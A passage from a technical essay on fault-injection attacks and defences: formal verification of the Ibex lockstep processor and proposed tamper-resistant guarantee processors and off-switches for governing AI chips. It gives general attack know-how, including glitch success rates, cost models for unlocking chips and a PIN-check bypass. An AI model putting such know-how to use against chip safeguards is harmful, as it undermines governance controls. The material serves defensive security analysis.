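If no alarm goes off for n + d cycles, the outputs were correct for the first n. So an alarm always goes off within d cycles after a wrong output, unless one has gone off already. Tollec and colleagues use the name "k-secure" in their preprint and "k-fault secure" in the published version.

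For Ibex, d is 2, so a wrong value can leave the processor two cycles before the alarm goes off. The definition also allows false alarms, so even a circuit that raised an alarm in every cycle would be k-secure. The property therefore protects the outputs but doesn't stop an attacker who only wants to halt the chip.

### Why checking a fixed number of cycles is not enough

The difficult part of the definition is "every n". Earlier tools such as FIVER and SYNFI compare a normal run with a faulty one for a fixed number of cycles. This works for an encryption circuit, which finishes after a known number of cycles. But in a processor, a flipped bit can stay in a register until the program next reads it, which may be millions of cycles later.

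A toy circuit shows the problem. It has two one-bit registers, a and b, which both start at 0, and two inputs, x and *read*. In every cycle it does the following:

```
output := a if read is 1, otherwise 0
check  := b if read is 1, otherwise 0
raise the alarm if output and check differ
a := a XOR x
b := b XOR x
```

Without faults, a and b are always equal. Suppose that in cycle 1 a fault flips the new value on its way into a.

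| Cycle | x | *read* | Correct a | Actual a | b | Output | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | Yes |

In a check of the first three cycles, the outputs are correct and no alarm goes off. The result would be the same if the circuit had no alarm, so the check doesn't show what happens in cycle 4. A check of 1,000 cycles has the same weakness if *read* stays at 0 throughout.

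Longer checks also quickly become impractical. An earlier tool that modelled Ibex and its program together took five minutes to check 46 instructions, with faults only in the shadow core's registers. It could not handle more than about a hundred instructions.

### A proof that advances one cycle at a time

Tollec and colleagues avoid long runs by dividing the registers into groups. A group is wrong if any register in it differs from the normal run. For an attacker with one fault, the groups must meet these conditions whenever there is no alarm in the current cycle or the next d:

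1. If no group is wrong and a fault occurs now, at most one group is wrong in the next cycle.
2. If one group is already wrong and no new fault occurs, at most one group is wrong in the next cycle.
3. In both cases, the outputs in the current cycle are correct.

At the start of a run, no group is wrong. The conditions then ensure that, after any number of cycles without an alarm, at most one group is wrong and every output has been correct. The argument is an induction over clock cycles, like the induction over rounds for LAPSE's loop. It also holds for any program, because instructions reach the cores as inputs and the conditions must hold for all inputs and all register contents.

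If the attacker can inject k faults, the number of wrong groups must never exceed the number of faults injected so far. There must also be at least k + 1 groups, because otherwise the attacker could make all of them wrong at once, leaving no correct group to compare with.

In the toy circuit, a and b can each form a group. If the inputs arrive intact, a new fault in a, or in the logic that feeds it, can corrupt only a, and the same goes for b. If the fault changes the output or the comparison result, the alarm goes off.

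Now suppose a is already wrong and b is right. If *read* is 1, the output and the check differ and the alarm goes off. If *read* is 0, the output is 0, which is correct. Both registers then combine with the same x, so a stays wrong and b stays right. The case where only b is wrong works the same way. The proof is about one cycle at a time, but it applies to every cycle, however late.

The assumption about the inputs is essential because if a fault flips x before it reaches the two registers, both become wrong in the same way and the comparison finds no difference. Ibex turned out to have a weakness of this kind.

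### Finding the groups

In a real core, one wrong register soon affects others, so most of the core has to be in a single group, within which errors can spread freely. Tollec and colleagues find the groups with a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Each register starts as its own group. The solver looks for a case in which more groups become wrong than the faults allow without raising an alarm. If it finds one, the tool merges some of the groups and repeats the search until no such case remains.

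The tool runs another search for faults that can still corrupt an output. It lists their locations as exceptions and proves the circuit secure against faults everywhere else. For Ibex, it only has to follow the circuit for two steps, however long the program is.

This method can fail on a secure circuit because the solver considers all register contents, including combinations that the chip may never reach. A person therefore has to examine each apparent attack.

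The tool works on the netlist, the list of gates and connections that a synthesis program produces from the designers' description. This matters because synthesis, like compilation, can change what the designers wrote. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* warns that synthesis tools aim for small, efficient circuits, which makes redundancy an obvious candidate for removal. Tollec and colleagues used the open-source synthesis program Yosys. A manufacturer that used a different program would get a different netlist and would need to repeat the proof on it.

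Before turning to Ibex, the team tried the method on encryption circuits that others had analysed. They proved an AES circuit secure against two faults in under four hours on a laptop, whereas FIVER had needed 130 hours on a server. They also found working attacks on circuits designed to withstand three faults. These attacks change the calculation, its redundant counterpart and the checker at the same time. The proof for three faults succeeded in 55 hours when the team assumed that 22 bits of the AES checker, the ones a laser attacker would want to hit, were immune.

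### The results for Ibex

The table gives the results for one bit flip. A gate equivalent is a unit of circuit size, based on the area of one simple gate.

| Part of the processor | Gate equivalents | Fault locations | Groups | Undetected locations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register file | 12,075 | 8,331 | 1,326 | 172 | 1.5 minutes |
| Cores in lockstep | 117,998 | 116,561 | 1,108 | 0 | 25 hours |
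| Whole processor | 130,194 | 125,080 | 2,438 | The same 172 | 42 hours |

The lockstep proof failed at first because the tool merged every register into one group. A one-bit register switches the comparison on. The comparison has to be off for two cycles after a reset, while the shadow core catches up, and the solver kept it off. Tollec and colleagues then assumed that the register starts at 1, as it does in normal operation, and the proof succeeded. A fault could still flip the register later and switch off the whole lockstep check. This does no harm alone, but a second fault in the main core could then go undetected. The OpenTitan project accepted a change that strengthens this part of the design.

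The finished proof treats the main core as one group and the shadow core as another. The 1,106 other groups consist of registers that a fault can't corrupt without raising an alarm. The proof covers every register between the pipeline stages, including those that control forwarding. Laurent and colleagues defeated several software defences by flipping just one bit in such a register. On Ibex, a flip like that in either core can't change an output without raising an alarm.

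Ibex's designers aimed to withstand one fault. When Tollec and colleagues allowed two, the tool merged the cores into one group within seconds, because two faults can cause the same error in both cores. Two faults in one run were also enough to break the Xbox One.

### A correct value from the wrong register

The 172 undetected locations are all in the logic that selects which register to read. Suppose register 5 contains 12, register 7 contains 40, and the program tries to read register 5. A flipped bit in the selection logic can make the processor read register 7 instead. The error-detecting code doesn't detect this, because 40 arrives with its correct check bits.

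Lockstep doesn't detect the fault either. The main core reads the register file once, and the shadow core gets a copy of the same value two cycles later. Both cores then calculate with 40 and produce identical outputs, just as both registers in the toy circuit store a wrong x.

The code protects stored values and the lockstep protects calculations. Both work as intended, but neither protects the selection logic that lies between them. The vulnerable locations make up about 0.14% of the total, so random testing could easily have missed them.

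### Testing programs against the remaining faults

An attacker can exploit a hardware weakness only if the software running on the chip makes it harmful. Tollec and colleagues therefore simulated a complete OpenTitan chip running real programs and injected only the faults that the proof had not ruled out. This made it practical to test much longer programs. The secure-boot code they examined has 2,526 instructions, and testing it took about two and a half hours.

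The simulated attacker wanted this code to accept software with an invalid signature. In each of 1,907 clock cycles, the team tried 64 faults, probably one for each of the 32 registers on each of the two channels the core uses to read them. None of the 122,048 faults got past the check, because the code's defences caught the errors that the hardware missed.

This result is weaker than the hardware proof because it comes from simulation, which doesn't cover every possible input. In 26,810 of the runs, about 22%, the program hadn't finished when the simulator stopped it, though it hadn't started the attacker's software either. The team also assumed that OpenTitan's separate accelerator had already computed the signature correctly, so the test doesn't cover faults during that calculation.

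Other programs did worse, including a simple AES program that is not part of OpenTitan. OpenTitan's own library does AES in dedicated hardware. About 9% of 5,760 faults corrupted the key schedule, and about 10% of 38,912 corrupted the encryption, in ways that known attacks can use to recover the key. Most successful faults hit instructions that load or store data.

All eight versions of VerifyPIN, the PIN-checking benchmark, were vulnerable too. In six of them, a single fault could make the program accept a wrong PIN. One way to do this was to replace the address of the stored PIN with the address of the entered one, so that the program compared the entered PIN with itself. Each of the eight versions also had between 61 and 95 faults that left the attacker with at least three tries after a wrong guess.

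### Searching for attacks with InjectV

*InjectV* analyses VerifyPIN from the software side. It starts a simulated RISC-V computer once and saves its state, so each experiment can start from there. It then records which instructions run when the PIN is right and, optionally, when it is wrong. By comparing these records with the program's machine code, it finds places where a fault is likely to matter: the point where the runs diverge, branches that decide the outcome, and values the program will use soon. It also looks for instructions that a few flipped bits would make useful to an attacker, for example by changing "jump if equal" to "jump if not equal".

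In 46,067 simulations aimed at such places, the tool found 48 successful attacks. The same number of random faults produced 2. *InjectV* reports that its method is 24 times as efficient, but a ratio based on two random successes is very uncertain. One more or one fewer random success would have changed it to 16 or 48. The number of successful attacks was similar for all versions of VerifyPIN, including the most heavily protected.

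The Ibex proof and the InjectV simulator serve different purposes. InjectV can show that an attack exists, but 46,067 failed attempts would not have ruled one out. It changes only the registers and memory that software can see, so it would not have revealed the gap in Ibex's selection logic. It also doesn't establish which faults a particular chip would detect, so on a processor with lockstep, some of the attacks it finds might only set off the alarm.

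On the other hand, a programmer can use InjectV without the chip's netlist, which few manufacturers publish. The groups of registers also help only on redundant hardware. An ordinary core with no shadow core or error-detecting codes has nothing to compare, so there is no such property to prove, and its programmers have to search for attacks and protect the software.

### Closing the gap

Tollec and colleagues protected the selection logic by changing how it represents a register's number. Their version uses one wire per register, and exactly one wire may be 1 at a time. With four registers, the choice of register 2 could be 0100. Flipping any one bit gives either 0000 or a pattern with two 1s, such as 0110, and a checking circuit raises an alarm in both cases. The selected wire then lets each of the register's bits through separately. A fault in that part of the circuit therefore changes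 only one bit of the value, and the error-detecting code catches the change.

The tool proved the new register file secure against any single bit flip in about a minute and a half. The new version is slightly smaller, at 11,913 gate equivalents. Because no undetected locations remain, there is no need to simulate individual programs under this fault model. Even the simple AES program and the unprotected VerifyPIN are safe from a single flipped bit in the processor, as long as the chip acts on the alarm.

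The OpenTitan project adopted the change, and *Security Features* in an older edition of the Ibex documentation describes it. lowRISC says the method led it to find and fix a vulnerability in the lockstep architecture before sending the chip for manufacture.

The design has changed again since then. According to the current edition of the Ibex documentation's *Security Features*, the main core now controls a register file that holds the data, while the shadow core controls a separate one that holds the check bits. If a fault makes the main core read register 7 instead of register 5, the shadow core should still fetch the check bits for register 5, which usually won't match. But seven check bits have only 128 possible values, so two unrelated numbers have the same check bits about one time in 128. Whether an attacker can exploit this with a single fault depends on the selection logic. The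 2024 proof doesn't cover the new arrangement, but rerunning the tool would take only a few days of computing.

### From one flipped bit to a real glitch

The proof assumes that one bit flips for one moment. A laser aimed at a single transistor comes close to this, but a voltage glitch reaches the whole chip and can disturb many bits in both cores at once. The two-cycle delay makes it unlikely that both cores will produce the same error, and mismatched errors would raise the alarm. That is a sensible engineering argument, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover permanent damage to the circuit, which Tollec and colleagues leave for future work.

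They also analysed a development version of Ibex, without its instruction cache and with its sleep mode disabled. The proof doesn't cover memory, the encryption accelerators or the circuits that respond to Ibex's alarm. Those response circuits are especially important because Ibex doesn't correct most of the errors it detects. It signals an alarm and relies on the rest of the chip to act, so an attacker who could suppress that response would not need to defeat the lockstep.

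Only tests on finished chips can show how often real glitches stay within the fault model. lowRISC doesn't inject faults into prototypes on programmable chips, because the results don't carry over reliably to the final silicon. lowRISC and its partners have published a kit of more than 230 tests for the finished chip, covering fault injection and attacks that measure power consumption or radiation. lowRISC has also modified a simulator to run the same fault experiments as a laser laboratory, so that engineers can trace what happened inside the chip.

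Fraunhofer AISEC has tested engineering samples and production chips, including the Ibex core, with lasers and other methods. Its announcement, *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, says the evaluation led to "several hardening measures" that will benefit future chips. It doesn't give success rates or say whether any attack succeeded. The testers evidently found something to improve, but without details nobody outside the project can tell whether it involved a fault that the proof had excluded.

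## The guarantee processor proposed for AI chips

OpenTitan is one of two open-source designs that could become the basis of the guarantee processor, which would enforce agreed rules on an AI chip's owner. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple describe the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They had in mind rival governments that agree to limit AI, for example by capping the size of training runs, but don't want to show each other their models or data. The guarantee processor would be sealed in a secure enclosure with the AI chip, where it would check compliance locally and reveal only the result.

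### How it would check a rule

In the strongest version of the design, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer the guarantee processor can read. The guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, and signs statements about the work the AI chip has done. In one configuration, owners can run anything and use the signed statements as evidence of what they ran. In another, the guarantee processor blocks any work that breaks the rules.

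Petrie and Aarne work through one rule in detail in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The rule limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough measure of the model's capability. Large training runs use many chips, so each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work contributed to its data, and attaches this log to everything it sends.

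Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the processors kept only running totals, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. A log with a separate entry for each chip lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips takes about 30 MB. If a fault made one processor leave out an entry, chips that received its data could report too low a total.

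The rules can change after the chips are in use. A guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties, such as four out of six governments, have signed it. It could also stop the AI chip if the owner goes too long, perhaps three months, without installing a required update.

### What formal verification could contribute

Dalrymple (known as Davidad) originally proposed a device with no software bugs that would also withstand any physical tampering. It would enforce the rules by itself, so no authority would need to inspect the chips or even know where they were. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple argued that HACMS, a US defence research programme, had already shown in the 2010s how to build software without exploitable bugs. Dalrymple expected AI to make the necessary proofs much easier to produce, and the AI-written proof of xv6 has since borne this out. Dalrymple thought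 it "less clearly possible" to secure the hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks.

The best candidate for a proof is probably the lowest layer of firmware. In the original concept, this layer would restrict what later updates could do, such as by preventing a government from adding a secret way to monitor owners. Nobody could be allowed to update this layer, since an update could remove the restriction. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could include it, partly because the firmware would have to be perfect from the start, a difficulty that a proof would address.

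A proof could also show that the processor never accepts an update without enough valid signatures, assuming the chip executes the check correctly. But even if six governments must sign, each chip still makes a single yes-or-no decision about whether they have, much like line 5 of the PIN check. Requiring several signatures doesn't protect that decision from a glitch, so the processor would also need defences with proofs that account for faults, such as those for LAPSE or Ibex.

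### What the proposal says about faults

Petrie and Aarne devote only a few sentences to fault injection. They warn that a voltage glitch during secure boot could let unauthorised firmware run if the chip has no protection against glitches. In a footnote, they mention the common defence of repeating important steps.

The requirements for the guarantee processor include glitch protection and the ability to run in lockstep, but no fault model, so a chip that withstands only one flipped bit could meet them. Repeating a calculation would be too weak a defense by itself, since Hextree caused the same error in both copies of a calculation on the RP2350. The fault model should be among the first decisions for a device meant to withstand attacks by governments.

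### Three processors and a vote

Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers. All three would run the same instructions, and the system would act on the majority's answer. The main purpose is to guard against a backdoor in one manufacturer's processor, but the vote could also help against glitches.

Suppose a glitch has probability p of making any one processor wrongly approve a job, and that the three processors fail independently. The vote fails if at least two of them do, which has probability

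3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and each attempt takes three seconds, the owner of a chip with one guarantee processor succeeds after 50 minutes on average. Against the vote, success takes about 11.6 days on average.

The faults would probably not be fully independent, though, because the processors would sit in the same enclosure and might share a power supply. If one attempt in 100,000 made two processors fail together, the average wait would drop to under three days. Using processors from different manufacturers should make such failures rarer, since different circuits fail under different conditions. A delay between the processors, like the one between Ibex's two cores, would also help. But a fault in the circuit that counts the votes, or a wrong value that reaches all three processors, could still bypass this protection.

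The designers also have to decide how many approvals a job needs:

| A job runs if | Processors the owner must fool to run a forbidden job | Dishonest processors needed to block a permitted job |
|---|---|---|
| At least one approves | 1 | 3 |
| At least two approve | 2 | 2 |
| All three approve | 3 | 1 |

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in another footnote that using more manufacturers means more parties could sabotage the chip. A single dishonest processor can't block a job in a majority vote, but it might do damage in other ways, such as by disturbing a shared power supply.

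One of the manufacturers might also be helping the owner. If a country has put a backdoor in one of the three processors, it already controls one vote and needs to cause a successful fault in only one of the other two. The chance of that is 2p − p², or about 2 in 1,000 per attempt, so the average wait is 25 minutes. That makes the vote about twice as easy to defeat as a single processor without a backdoor. Voting is still far more secure than relying on a single processor with a backdoor, so it makes most sense when nobody can agree on one manufacturer to trust.

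Voting among the three processors protects their decisions but not their secrets. If all three hold the same signing key, the owner can steal it from the weakest one. Each processor should therefore have its own key, and inspectors should require at least two signatures on every statement.

### Three kinds of enclosure

Petrie and Aarne consider three ways to protect the hardware from its owner.

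**Tamper-evident enclosures** let inspectors see that someone has broken in. They could use seals and round-the-clock cameras, like those used to monitor nuclear materials, and data centres typically have the cameras already. The enclosures probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but it would be hard to open a large fraction of a data centre's enclosures unnoticed.

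**Tamper-responsive enclosures** erase their secret keys when their sensors detect a break-in. A fine conductor can run back and forth through the walls, so that drilling or cutting changes its electrical properties. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and rapid temperature changes. If the aim is to enforce rules on future use, the enclosure must also disable the AI chip permanently, for example by discharging large capacitors into it. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the owner unplugs the machine.

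**Enclosures with a physically unclonable function** derive a secret key from the physical properties of their own walls. Small manufacturing variations make each enclosure different, and a circuit measures them whenever the device needs the key. Damaging the walls changes the measurements and destroys the key. This works without a battery, but it has three weaknesses:

- Deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds.
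- The key passes through ordinary wires and registers when the device uses it, so someone who can measure those may still obtain it.
- Losing the key stops the AI chip only if the chip needs it, perhaps to decrypt its firmware. If an employee of the manufacturer leaked the decrypted firmware, owners could use it on all their chips.

The second and third kinds are much harder to achieve than the first. In Crowd Supply's *Evaluating Our Hardware Security*, the developers of Precursor, a secure handheld device, call tamper resistance (the ability to keep secrets from someone who holds the device) "a largely unsolved problem".

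### Certification and cooling

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic hardware. Its highest level, level 4, requires a casing that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, as well as protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices certified at this level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but the manufacturers publish little about how the defences work, and Petrie and Aarne believe that governments can probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

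Researchers extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, by exploiting its software without opening the casing. Their attack is a good reason to want verified software inside an enclosure.

Most cryptographic devices are small and give off little heat, while a single Nvidia B200 chip can produce 1,200 watts. According to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, the company Private Machines has had an entire server certified at level 4, so the method is not limited to small cards. An AI server is still a harder case because its cooling system must carry far more heat through the wall.

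The wall could go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Air could instead pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect any change in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, one loop could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Petrie and Aarne describe these as possibilities and report no tests of them on AI chips.

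Repairs are another problem, since nobody should open an enclosure once it is closed. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 chips and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips could have a hardware problem as often as once a month. Not every problem needs a repair, and the manufacturer could include spare chips. Smaller enclosures would lose fewer working chips when something breaks, but larger ones are easier to design and cool.

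### How an enclosure changes the odds

An enclosure makes fault injection harder by limiting the owner's access to the chip, the number of attempts and the ability to keep an attack secret.

The enclosure's walls keep lasers and electromagnetic coils too far from the chip for the precise attacks that worked on the RP2350, unless the owner gets through the wall first. The walls protect less against voltage glitches because the owner supplies the electricity. Voltage regulators and sensors inside the enclosure would have to block or detect disturbances that arrive through the power cable.

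A tamper response limits the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and triggers the response with probability q, the chance of success before the chip is lost is p / (p + q). The same formula applies to attacks that use memory errors, which might crash a Java virtual machine. The table uses an invented p of 1 in 100,000.

| Chance that an attempt triggers the response | Chance of success before losing the chip | Average number of chips used per success |
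|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.002% | 50,001 |

If the chip does not respond to attacks, its owner can keep trying until one succeeds. With good sensors that trigger the chip's destruction, the same attack would use up thousands of expensive chips. But sensors that respond to every small disturbance would also destroy chips by mistake. If each chip had one false alarm per thousand years, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year.

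The owner can also look for disturbances that the sensors miss. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that every government could check it for backdoors, and an owner could practise on copies outside an enclosure to learn how the processor responds to faults. But the owner would have to sacrifice complete units to learn how the enclosure responds.

Inspections take away secrecy. Suppose an owner has opened 100 of 10,000 enclosures, and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they recognise tampering whenever they see it, the chance that they find at least one opened enclosure is about

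1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the owner has opened only one enclosure, the chance falls to 3%. Random inspections therefore work well against owners who tamper with many chips, but poorly against someone who needs to steal only one key. They may also miss a voltage glitch, because it can leave the enclosure intact.

### Nvidia's firmware and Caliptra

Some existing processors could do part of this job. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small RISC-V processors on each of its AI chips, and some of them can access everything on the chip, including its memory. With Nvidia's help, a firmware update might turn one into a guarantee processor.

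Petrie and Aarne say the security code on these processors appears to be formally verified, based on a case study from AdaCore, a company that sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs about programs. SPARK proofs can show, for example, that a program never reads past the end of an array, but they don't cover faults. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari quotes RAND researchers who found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

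The other open-source starting point is Caliptra, a small security processor that chip designers can build into data-centre chips to check firmware and hold the chip's identity. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review it. The review, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), found that Caliptra's only defence against faults was a check on function calls.

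For a protected call, the program reads a counter and calls the function, which adds 1 to the counter. The program then subtracts 1 and compares the result with the first reading, which it should match. If a fault skips the call, the result is 1 too low and the program stops. The program also pauses for a random time before and after the call.

This defence had several gaps:

- It protected only functions that a programmer had marked, and some critical functions had no mark.
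- Only the boot ROM used it. The firmware that runs afterwards did not, and neither did the libraries and drivers within the ROM.
- It did not protect reads from memory, so a fault could change a value such as the setting that controls debugging.

Kisliakov and colleagues compare adding such checks by hand to playing whack-a-mole. For memory reads, they recommend reading more than once and encoding settings in several bits. A compiler that inserts the checks would prevent many omissions. But the hardened CompCert can't do this for Caliptra because Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust and CompCert compiles C.

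The review also found a serious flaw that an attacker could exploit without a glitch. Another part of the chip could interfere with the hash calculation, so that Caliptra checked a genuine firmware image but loaded a malicious one. Courdesses achieved much the same result on the RP2350 with a laser. A proof that included the rest of the chip's behaviour could have exposed the flaw in Caliptra, but would not have prevented the laser attack. Caliptra's developers fixed all the reported flaws by mid-October 2023 and began work on further defences against faults.

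Kisliakov and colleagues conclude that software checks only lower an attacker's success rate, and that sensors in the silicon are the most effective defence. Attackers got around such sensors on the RP2350, so a guarantee processor would need sensors, software checks and redundancy like Ibex's.

### Progress and criticism by 2026

The proposal has become less ambitious since it first appeared. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, required that even highly sophisticated tampering be unable to bypass the checks without destroying the chip. It predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and argued that the technology would remove the need for inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues considered occasional inspections a practical necessity for early versions, because nobody could justify so much trust in a device before it had been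 widely used.

In April 2026, Ansari still classed the design as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, but it monitors a chip's power consumption and is not a complete system. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says that the start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware and claims that they prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but gives no test results.

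Ansari's main technical criticism is that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure. Concentrating the defences in one place makes them easier to strengthen, but an owner who defeats that processor controls the whole chip. Nobody has published measurements of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, but estimated that a design built into new AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, it would do so between 2030 and 2034. Adding the parts to existing machines could take two to four years if it proved straightforward, but an owner could disconnect them more easily.

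AI companies may buy enclosures to protect their own models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection on AI chips that hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Protecting only the security processor isn't enough, because the AI chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. The standard lets each organisation choose the mechanism. This is an easier first use for enclosures than restraining the buyer, because here the buyer wants the enclosure to work.

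*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another approach, which leaves the AI chips unchanged. It records fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence of what the cluster did. The recording equipment still needs protection so that the owner can't falsify these records. The method can't detect chips that the owner never declared.

### Owners under inspection and owners in full control

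How strong the hardware has to be depends on whether the owner needs to hide the attack. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who break the rules openly.

A company under domestic regulation would normally have to cheat in secret. It has to limit the number of employees who know, because any of them might report it, and it has to explain any chips that inspectors can't find. Cheating is still possible under these conditions, and dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's deception over emissions tests. But a tamper-evident enclosure, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers could make the risk of cheating greater than the benefit, even if a skilled attacker could defeat the guarantee processor.

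A government that has signed a treaty is also covert for as long as it wants others to believe it complies. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the task, and if it helped design the enclosure, it might have left a weakness there on purpose. Ansari argues that such cases should be held to the standard used for nuclear inspections, which aim to ensure that any cheating leaves evidence.

If the government abandons the treaty and expels the inspectors, evidence of tampering no longer matters. The only remaining protections are the limits on access and attempts, and thousands of specialists can work openly to defeat them. Ansari expects physical attacks by governments not to scale, because editing or probing the circuits of thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive. This is plausible for attacks that use ion beams and microscopic probes, but less convincing for voltage glitches,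 because a modchip can repeat a known attack cheaply on each device.

The number of chips a government must break also depends on its aim. Breaking one may be enough to steal a model or a signing key, while escaping a limit on training could require unlocking thousands or even millions.

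## An off-switch made of thousands of separate circuits

James Petrie, who helped design the guarantee processor, later proposed spreading out the checks to avoid that processor's single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into the AI chip itself. Each block would stop one piece of the chip from working unless the block had recently received a signed licence.

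*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, had already proposed licences that expire, with a single hardened security module that would block a chip whose licence was out of date. Petrie had also designed an off-switch in firmware, but thought that a sophisticated physical attack might defeat it at a single point. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, but Petrie argues that with thousands of blocks the attacker has to succeed every time.

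### How one block works

Each block is a dead man's switch, which turns things off unless it keeps receiving permission. A switch that waited for an "off" signal would be useless on a stolen chip, because the thief could disconnect the chip from the internet and shield it from radio signals. A block gets permission in five steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which it will use only once.
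2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of governments.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry.
5. If the signature is valid for that nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and each operation the block permits reduces it by one. If a licence were worth 1,000 operations, the block would permit 1,000 and then stop the logic it controls until another licence arrived. This logic can be as simple as sending data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If blocks all over the chip stopped doing such jobs, the chip's results would be useless.

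The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie considers about 36 trillion past licences, the number that a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need over five years if each block needed two a day. The chance that a new nonce matches one from those licences is about 1 in 10²⁵. This assumes that the random number generator works. If an attacker could make it repeat a number, an old licence would pass the check with a genuine signature. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness.

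The signature check takes up most of the block. Engineers have built circuits for it with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator can be built with as few as 70 transistors, and Petrie estimates that the whole block needs about 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

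In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari calls this budget tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against attackers who measure power consumption to learn secrets. The main design needs little protection against power measurement, because a public key is not secret. Glitch detectors would take up space, but even if each block grew to ten times its size, 1,000 of them would still fit in 0.5% of the chip.

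### What it costs to unlock 10,000 chips

Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main attacker in this threat model is a secret project outside government, with a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise. A more ambitious version of the design would also withstand a state that attacks its chips openly. Such a state might have helped to manufacture the chips, or might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

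If an attack costs F to develop and c to carry out on each chip, unlocking N chips costs

F/N + c

per chip. A billion dollars spread over 10,000 chips is 100,000 dollars each.

An attacker could edit the circuits. The ion-beam machines that can read a chip's memory can also modify its logic, as jonathan h points out. Zonenberg and colleagues put the price of such a machine at 200 dollars an hour. If each edit takes an hour and bypasses one check, the machine time for a chip with a single check costs 200 dollars, or 2 million dollars for 10,000 chips. If the attacker has to bypass 5,001 of 10,000 blocks on each chip, it costs about a million dollars per chip, or 10 billion for all 10,000 chips. The edits could also destroy most of the chips. If one edit in 1,000 ruined the chip, only about 1 chip in 150 would still work after 5,001 edits. Petrie proposes putting the security transistors right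 beside the logic they control, which would make such damage more likely.

An attack that defeats all the blocks at once would be far cheaper. If it cost 100 million dollars to develop and required a 100-dollar modchip for each chip, the total for 10,000 chips would be 10,100 dollars per chip. A well-funded project would therefore look for a disturbance that reaches every block, such as a voltage glitch.

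### Glitching 10,000 blocks

Petrie gives three answers to voltage and laser glitching. Glitches are usually unreliable even against one circuit, and here the attacker has to defeat thousands. The blocks can make their critical checks at random times, so the attacker can't time one glitch to hit them all. Each block can also contain a glitch detector that resets its allowance.

Suppose that a glitch makes each block accept a false licence with probability 1%, independently of the others. This is close to the 1.4% that Liu and colleagues report for clock and voltage glitches. Out of 10,000 blocks, about 100 would fail, give or take about 10, which is far short of the 5,001 needed for a majority. The attacker would have an even chance of unlocking that many with one glitch only if it made each block accept the licence about half the time.

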